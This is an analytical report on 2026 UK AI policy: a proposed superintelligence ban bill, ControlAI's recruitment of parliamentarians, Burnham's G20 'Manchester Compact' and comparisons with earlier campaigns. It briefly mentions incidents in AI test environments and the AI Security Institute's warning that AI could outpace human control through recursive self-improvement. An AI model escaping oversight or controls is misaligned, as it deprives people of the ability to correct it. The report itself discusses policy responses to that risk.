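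This reading of the incidents is sensible, because a company can fix a badly configured test environment. It is less convincing as an answer to Sobel, whose bill concerns systems that could defeat such controls. The AI Security Institute employs specialists in this kind of testing and still had an incident of its own, after which it stopped the work and published an investigation. Precautions that look adequate on paper may be hard to apply consistently. Narayan accepted that if AI advanced faster than the techniques for controlling it, the risk to public safety and national security could be significant.

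On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan requesting an update. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough after the OpenAI incident or whether he was considering new statutory requirements. Narayan did not answer this in his statement three days later.

Ministers revealed little more during the rest of the month. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, denying that he had written to Cabinet colleagues on the subject and saying that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ministers often use such phrases to avoid committing themselves, and although this one literally includes a ban, nothing else he wrote to Byrne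 suggests that a ban was a serious option.

On the day of the letter, Lord Goldsmith pursued its international request separately by tabling a written question about what discussions ministers were having with other governments on regulating the dangers of superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Lord Wood of Anfield's answer of 28 September. Wood restated the point-of-use approach, then cited the AI Security Institute's information sharing with its counterparts abroad and the international evaluation network that Britain chairs. These are exchanges of research and test results. He did not mention talks about common rules, a treaty or the G20.

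Burnham was more forthcoming that autumn at his first Labour conference as leader, within a few weeks of the government receiving the letter. He promised to put AI "centre stage" during the presidency of the G20, the forum the signatories had suggested, and to develop a "new global code" afterwards, according to Breese. The government again turned down their law at the same conference, where Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

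### What happened to the bill

Sobel's bill was due for second reading on Friday 13 November, but it is not among the 22 private members' bills on UK Parliament's list of Commons business for that day. MPs therefore cannot have debated or voted on the superintelligence ban that day.

Thirteen of the 22 bills on the list belonged to the Conservative MP Christopher Chope. Even if Sobel's bill had been listed, it would have had almost no chance of a debate unless it was near the top.

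The bill may have been absent because Sobel put it off to a later Friday, as many MPs do when they know their private members' bills won't be reached, or because he had not yet had the text printed, as he must before second reading. It isn't clear which applied, or whether he has named a new date. A bill that misses a Friday survives until the session of Parliament ends, but without ministers' support this one had little prospect of a debate.

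MPs had another chance to discuss the subject six days later, on 19 November, when Ben Lake, the Plaid Cymru MP who had called for a worldwide ban the previous December, led a debate on the risks of advanced AI. It was the main Commons chamber's first debate on regulating such systems, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Earlier debates had been in Westminster Hall or the Lords. Lake planned to ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, restrictions on developing what he called "runaway machine intelligence", and British leadership on international cooperation through the G20.

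Only one of Lake's two domestic requests, the restriction on "runaway" AI, would necessarily limit what companies build. The term "runaway" needs a legal definition as much as "superintelligence" does.

### What two committees proposed

A week after the bill's introduction, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report calling for a very different kind of AI law. Sobel had succeeded Lord Alton as chair of the committee, which draws its members from both Houses. *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) sets out the proposals, which cover AI throughout the economy, from systems that make decisions about individuals to the models underneath them.

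The committee wanted the law to sort AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would face few duties, while those with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval in advance. After a public consultation on the details, Parliament would ban some uses, possibly including subliminal techniques and improper profiling or use of biometric data. A single independent regulator would write codes of practice, require transparency and punish breaches.

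The prohibitions the committee announced apply to uses of AI that violate people's rights, much like the practices banned by the EU's AI Act. None of them concerns superintelligence. The requirement for prior approval of high-risk AI, a form of licensing, comes closer to Sobel's aim, because a regulator could refuse to approve a superintelligent system. But refusal would depend on the regulator's judgment, whereas Sobel's bill would make building such a system a crime.

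Sobel could reasonably support both. He told the press that no country had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose and that protections "cannot wait". A committee chair needs colleagues to agree to a report, and this inquiry was about human rights, so the report's omission of the ban he supported is not evidence that he doubted it. The committee had studied AI regulation in detail and called for a strong law, but did not make a superintelligence ban one of its main proposals.

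The committee also found that regulators have no power to test an AI system before its release, or to stop the release if they consider the risk unacceptable. This affects every later promise about testing, since the AI Security Institute still depends on developers' consent. Parliament could grant these powers without waiting for any other country, though a company might respond by releasing its models elsewhere first.

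Byrne's committee reported on AI safety in mid-November. Two weeks later, he published the transcript of his exchange with Burnham, linked to the report, and wrote that it "set out many of the principles the PM picked up". In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) also told the prime minister that his principles echoed many of the committee's. Those principles, on human control, openness and outside checks, do not include a ban. By Byrne's account, then, the report favours oversight of AI development over prohibition, although shared principles are only a rough guide to a committee's recommendations.

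Byrne nevertheless shared many ban supporters' worry about companies using AI to improve AI without humans in the loop, research that Sobel's bill would partly criminalise. He told Burnham that companies were beginning to do this and that it created a new risk of losing control. He asked how the government would protect the country from that risk, and whether the laboratories would accept the principles.

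### Burnham before the Liaison Committee

Byrne put these questions to Burnham on 30 November at a hearing of the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of select committee chairs and questions the prime minister a few times a year. Burnham had chosen the hearing to announce what he called "a new conversation about AI".

He began with a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute's two directors, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). In the passages he read out, they reported that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They did not know how far this would go, or whether AI could eventually build better AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities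 could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

The directors also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof those methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is stronger evidence than the personal estimates of doom that Sobel quoted in his speech, because it comes from the body that tests these models for the government. It is still a warning about what could happen, and the directors carefully presented it as one.

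Burnham then proposed four principles, which his office calls guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

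He wants G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he hopes they will sign it at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states that, before the current G20 presidency ends with a meeting in Miami, the AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion.

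At home, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Sobel had tried to amend to create an emergency shutdown power. The government planned its own amendment, which would only commit to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

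His office called for urgent international agreement but did not announce a law on the most powerful AI models, so in practice he was pursuing international principles before a domestic bill. One argument for that order is that the main developers operate across borders, and a British law written first might clash with what other countries later agreed. Starting with international principles would also give companies less reason to argue that Britain was putting itself at a disadvantage.

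If ministers wait for a compact in November 2027, they are unlikely to get a bill through Parliament before well into 2028, and the next general election is due by August 2029. Labour promised binding regulation in 2024 and could easily reach that election without having delivered it. Barker (2026) adds in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, judging by his first four months in office.

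### The letter's requests compared with the principles

Burnham gave the signatories part of what they wanted abroad and nothing of what they wanted in domestic law.

| What the signatories requested | Government position by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill to ban superintelligence | Rejected on 8 September, with no later change announced | Refused |
| An international agreement, pursued through the G20 presidency | AI safety at the top of the agenda, with a Manchester Compact as the aim | Forum accepted; no commitment to a ban |
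| A coalition of the willing against the threat | G20 talks, and an offer of the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries | Partly met |

The second row matters most because a G20 compact would probably have less force than a treaty. The G20 cannot make law for its members, and its summits normally end in political commitments. Burnham's principles also assume that companies will keep building more capable AI. They concern how people supervise that work, and he named no system that developers would be barred from building.

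The first principle, which Burnham's office words as "humans must always retain control over AI systems", might nevertheless lead to a ban. ControlAI believes that nobody could control a superintelligence. If that is right, a government that took the principle seriously would have to prohibit one. A government that thinks engineers can solve the control problem would read the same words as a safety standard for systems it expects companies to build. Countries could therefore sign the compact while disagreeing about the question the letter's signatories care about most.

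The third principle could become binding regulation if Parliament or a treaty gave the experts a right of entry. For now, Burnham has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He did not say what would happen if experts found that a developer was managing the risks badly. An outside check is also worth much less if the company can decide what the public sees, and Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

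The signatories' phrase, "coalition of the willing", usually means a group of countries that go ahead without those that refuse. The G20 includes the United States and China and works by consensus, so an agreement there would be more valuable, but any reluctant member could weaken the text. Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. If he keeps to that view, Burnham may have to choose between a compact with very few demands and one that the United States does not join. A coalition of the willing would be the obvious fallback, though it could do little about American laboratories.

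### What moved Burnham

Burnham told the committee that his announcement had been prompted by the AI Security Institute, conversations with other leaders, and direct talks with the leading laboratories, where some people had told him that intervention was needed. He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He did not mention the September letter, the bill or ControlAI in that explanation, and neither did his office in its announcement.

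He also cited cyberattacks. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The week before his evidence, an attack had badly disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, and officials had taken some of its services offline. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled the attack, though investigators had not yet established who was responsible. According to Barker, Narayan advised people on 2 December to open a second bank account in case of similar attacks. That advice concerned criminals and hostile states using AI, which is a different danger from a superintelligence that nobody controls.

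Burnham's silence about the campaign proves little by itself, since prime ministers rarely credit backbenchers whose requests they have refused. The timing is more useful evidence. He made his G20 promise at a party conference within weeks of receiving the letter, so the letter may have had some effect. But he was about to chair the G20 and needed an agenda anyway, and the summer's incidents had already made AI an obvious choice. His much stronger language came in November, directly after the rise in attacks and the institute's warning.

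The institute, Byrne's committee and some people in the laboratories were all pressing Burnham to act on the loss of control, and he went a long way towards doing so. The parliamentarians who wrote in September were unusual in asking for a legal ban, and he took no steps towards one. If their letter had been the main cause of his change in position, he would probably have at least held a consultation on a ban or promised to raise one at the G20.

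It is more plausible that the campaign had an indirect effect. By November, MPs had spent a year hearing about superintelligence from ControlAI, from colleagues and in debates, so a prime minister who warned them about recursive self-improvement could expect to be taken seriously. The campaign probably made Burnham's announcement easier, but there's no good evidence that he would have said anything different without it.

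## How long the endorsements may last

Andy Burnham hopes that countries will sign a compact on AI in November 2027, and any British law would probably come later. ControlAI's supporters can influence either only if they still have their seats and still care about the subject then. About 15 of the 125 parliamentarians ControlAI counted on 5 May 2026 had left their legislatures by early December.

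### Seats lost in 2026

Scotland and Wales held parliamentary elections on 7 May, two days after the count. Of the 25 signatories in those parliaments, 15 were re-elected, based on a comparison of ControlAI's list with the names of the elected members.

| Signatories | On the May list | Kept or regained their seats |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish Parliament | 16 | 12 |
| Welsh Senedd | 9 | 3 |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 7 | No election due until 2027 |
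| Hereditary peers in the Lords | 8 | 4 |

The four signatories who left the Scottish Parliament (Bill Kidd, Gordon MacDonald, Kevin Stewart and Elena Whitham) all belonged to the SNP. They had apparently stood down, since the party won their seats with other candidates. Only about half of all members of the previous Parliament returned, a rather lower share than among the signatories.

The campaign lost much more in Wales, where only three of its nine known signatories returned: Heledd Fychan and Peredur Owen Griffiths of Plaid Cymru and Mike Hedges of Labour. Because the Senedd also grew from 60 seats to 96, the share of its members known to have signed fell from 15% to 3%. Again, about half of all the old members returned, but with so few signatories, their worse result could easily be chance.

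The change in the parties matters more. Five of the nine Welsh signatories were Labour members, and Labour won nine seats. Reform UK, which had no signatories anywhere in May, won 34 seats in Wales and 17 in Scotland. If Reform does as well at the next general election, ControlAI will have to recruit from a party it has so far failed to reach. More than half of the MPs ControlAI names are Labour, so a heavy Labour defeat would remove many of them at once.

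Hereditary peers, who sat in the Lords because of inherited titles, lost their seats on 29 April under an Act passed in March. Eight of them were signatories, so ControlAI's total of 125 included at least eight people who were no longer parliamentarians when it was counted.

Four of the eight soon returned. To end Conservative opposition to the Act, ministers had agreed to give some of the excluded peers new seats for life, and 26 of the 77 got one in June. They included Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, as well as Earl Howe, Viscount Colville of Culross and Lord Ravensdale.

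Lord Bethell, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Inglewood and Lord Strathcarron did not return to the House of Lords. Fairfax is the most serious loss, because he secured the January debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. Former peers can still lobby their old colleagues, but they cannot speak in the chamber or table amendments.

Lord Browne of Ladyton, one of the few signatories to argue for a ban at length, wrote in his article for RUSI that he was retiring from the Lords. Others may have to retire because Labour's manifesto promised to make peers leave at the end of the Parliament in which they turn 80. That would affect Lord Butler of Brockwell, who is 88, and Lord Howell of Guildford, who is 90.

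Subtracting the ten devolved members, the four hereditary peers and Browne leaves about 110 of the original 125, assuming nobody else has left. In late July, Ahmed still gave the total as more than 125, so either ControlAI had found replacements or it was still counting people who had left. A running total of everyone who has ever signed can only rise, so it is a poor measure of current support.

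### Signatories who become ministers

Signatories who keep their seats can still lose the freedom to campaign if they join the government. Burnham formed a new government in July 2026, and 33 of the named signatories were Labour MPs or peers, so some may well have taken posts. Any who did are bound by the government's refusal to support a ban and could not have signed the September letter. They could more easily support the campaign statement, because Labour itself had promised binding regulation.

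Alex Sobel and John McDonnell evidently stayed outside the government, because in September both publicly asked it to change its position. Sobel had seen the new ministry as an opportunity, arguing in his July article that because AI policy was now represented in Cabinet, ministers should treat superintelligence as a national security priority.

A minister who privately agrees with the campaign could help it more than several backbenchers could, but outsiders would struggle to detect that influence.

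### Who has gone beyond the statement

Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment, NC12, is the clearest test of whether signatories will do more than sign, because Parliament published the names of its 12 sponsors. Nine are on ControlAI's list. Any of the other three, Samantha Niblett, George Freeman and Iqbal Mohamed, could be among the five signatories ControlAI counted but did not name.

Looked at the other way, only nine of the 44 named MPs on the list, or one in five, sponsored the amendment.

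| Party | Named MPs who signed the statement | Of whom sponsored NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 7 |
| SNP | 5 | 0 |
| Green | 4 | 0 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 1 |
| Conservative | 3 | 1 |
| Others | 3 | 0 |

Seven of the amendment's nine sponsors were Labour MPs, even though Labour MPs had the most to lose by sponsoring it. The simplest explanation is that Sobel asked people he knew. MPs who were never asked, or who disliked this particular power, could still vote for a stronger law, so one in five is a low estimate of how many would go further.

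The September letter matters more because it asked for a ban. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) names five of the letter's signatories, four of whom had also signed the campaign statement. Five names are too few to calculate how many people signed both.

About 88 of the statement's Westminster signatories still had seats by the autumn. If the letter had at most 79 names, at least nine of those 88 did not sign it, and probably more. Some may have been ministers or missed the email, while others presumably wanted regulation but not a ban.

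Sobel is the obvious link between the statement and the bill. He called for regulation in LabourList in December 2025, worked closely with ControlAI, and nine months later introduced the bill, which proposes a ban. ControlAI hopes its other supporters will also move towards backing a ban.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath has also gone further than the statement. As governments gathered for an AI summit in New Delhi, he urged Britain to lead a pause in developing the most advanced models, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. These two are among the campaign's most active supporters, and there is no comparable record for most of the others.

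No signatory appears to have withdrawn publicly. A quiet withdrawal would be hard to spot because the list published in May was five names short of the announced total, though slow updating seems a more likely reason for that gap than withdrawals. Supporters have had little reason to leave, since the government has never forced them to choose between the statement and their party.

### The comparison with eight earlier campaigns

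In May 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight earlier British campaigns. They chose campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting, and recorded how many people each recruited, how long it took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. Six of the eight sought support from members of the UK Parliament. The annual rates below are simple averages from their figures.

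| Campaign | Recruited | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 |
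| Results UK | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | 9 |

The other two campaigns recruited different kinds of people. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign got pledges from 1,152 local councillors in two months, and Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters.

ControlAI ranks near the top among the campaigns, as lgonza and the co-author claim, but the campaigns counted very different things. Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of the informal cross-party groups it supports. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group consisted of Conservative MPs who wrote letters to the Telegraph against climate policies. The Big Ask counted signatures on an early day motion.

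Averages also make old campaigns look slow, because a campaign usually recruits its most sympathetic people first and few of them are left after 40 years. ControlAI's own rate had already fallen to about five a month by the spring of 2026, or about 60 a year.

The claim that ControlAI was unusually efficient with its resources is less secure, because the figures do not show a clear lead over Zero Hour. ControlAI had about three parliamentary staff for 16 months, or about four staff-years, and recruited 31 signatories per staff-year. According to the same table, Zero Hour had one or two parliamentary staff over five and a half years and recruited between 22 and 45 per staff-year. ControlAI may still have been more efficient, since Zero Hour also had help from volunteers and more than 75,000 registered supporters.

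A deeper problem is that all eight campaigns in the assessment are, by its own description, well known and relatively successful. It includes no obscure campaigns that recruited quickly and then collapsed, so it cannot show how often fast recruitment leads to success. It also measures recruitment rather than legislation, and lgonza and the co-author accept that it remains to be seen whether ControlAI's support will produce a law.

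The researchers who compared the campaigns disclose ties to ControlAI. Those ties matter most where the researchers relied on judgement, in deciding which campaigns to include, how novel each issue was and how much each campaign asked of its supporters.

### Two campaigns that ended in legislation

Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask campaign in May 2005 with Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. The campaign called for a law that would bind governments to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which no country had at the time. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and more than 100 organisations joined a coalition. The campaign had 120 to 150 staff, at least ten of them working on Parliament.

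Eighteen months after the launch, Tony Blair's Labour government announced a Climate Change Bill in the Queen's Speech. It became law in November 2008 with almost unanimous support. The 412 signatures showed ministers that a bill would pass easily, but competition between the parties also helped. David Cameron had become Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted voters to see his party as greener. He and the Liberal Democrats both called for a climate bill before the government announced one. Labour risked looking less ambitious than its opponents if it refused.

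ControlAI's campaign was about 17 months old at the King's Speech of May 2026, in which ministers announced no AI bill.

The People's Pledge began in March 2011 to demand a referendum on Britain's membership of the EU. It signed up 87 MPs in a year, far fewer than the Big Ask. It started with strong advantages. John Mills, a wealthy Labour donor, chaired it, and Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, signed within ten days. A YouGov poll had already found that 61% of the public wanted a referendum.

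In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their whips and voted for a referendum on EU membership, but they lost. Prime Minister David Cameron promised one in January 2013, partly because the UK Independence Party was attracting Conservative voters. His backbenchers tried to guarantee it with a private member's bill, which passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Parliament did not pass a referendum law until 2015, after the Conservatives had won a majority and introduced a government bill. The referendum took place in June 2016.

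lgonza and the co-author credit the People's Pledge with contributing to this change, which is about as much as anyone can say. Conservatives had been arguing about Europe for decades, and Cameron might well have made the same promise without the campaign. The 81 rebels are better evidence of pressure than the 87 pledges, because they had risked their careers.

### Two campaigns with many supporters and no new act

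Zero Hour has the support of 192 MPs, more than twice as many as the People's Pledge had. Its Climate and Nature Bill would require faster cuts in emissions and the recovery of wildlife.

The bill got one of the few priority slots for private members' bills, and Roz Savage, a Liberal Democrat MP, brought it to the Commons in January 2025. The Labour government did not support it, and MPs adjourned the debate without voting on whether to approve it in principle. Ministers already had a climate law and a net zero target, so they could say they were acting on the problem while declining to do more. They can now answer ControlAI similarly by citing the AI Security Institute and the planned G20 compact.

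Conservatives with good contacts in the party founded the Conservative Environment Network in 2010, and MPs joined by endorsing broad environmental principles. At its peak it had more than 130 MPs, about 37% of the parliamentary party. After the 2024 election it had 49.

lgonza and the co-author take this fall as a warning against organising within one party, which is reasonable. But the Conservatives had only 121 MPs left after that election, and 49 is about 40% of them. The network had kept its share of the party while the party itself shrank. Individual MPs do not seem to have lost interest, and no campaigner could have protected them from the voters.

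The network's share of the party did not give it control of policy, though. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, the law that the Big Ask had won with her party's support. The network had never sought a single act of its own, so it would be unfair to judge it by whether it won one. But its experience suggests that agreement with general principles does little to hinder a leader when the party changes direction.

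### Why speed says little about a future law

About 13% of the Commons backed the People's Pledge and up to 30% has backed Zero Hour, but of the two, only the People's Pledge had its demand become law. In both that campaign and the Big Ask, a party in government adopted the demand as its own and gave it parliamentary time. No government has been willing to do that for Zero Hour.

The two campaigns that ended in legislation also recruited MPs faster than the other two, but four hand-picked cases cannot establish that speed predicts success. Public pressure is a more likely explanation. Both campaigns took up demands that many voters already supported or soon came to support, and that pressure made MPs quick to sign and gave party leaders a reason to act.

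ControlAI recruited parliamentarians quickly by sending advisers to talk to them one at a time, without much public pressure. Its UK subscribers had sent about 10,000 emails by May 2026, whereas some 200,000 people wrote to MPs for the Big Ask campaign. Recruiting this way was harder, but the speed is weaker evidence of what voters or party leaders want. Polls suggest that the public would like stricter rules on AI, but there is little sign yet that many people would change their vote over it.

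The campaign also lacks competition between the parties. Labour promised binding regulation before ControlAI's campaign began, so on that demand the campaign started further ahead than the Big Ask did. But no large rival party has put pressure on Labour over the delay by offering a tougher law of its own. The Conservatives have complained about the broken promise but have not adopted ControlAI's statement, and only one Liberal Democrat MP had signed it by May.

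A ban has even less support among party leaders. Ministers have rejected it, and neither the Conservatives nor the Liberal Democrats have made it party policy. Either party could adopt it before the election due by August 2029, perhaps after a serious accident, and Labour would then have to match the offer or explain why it would not. Labour faced the same choice in 2006, when Cameron called for a climate bill. Another 50 backbench signatures probably would not put Labour in that position.
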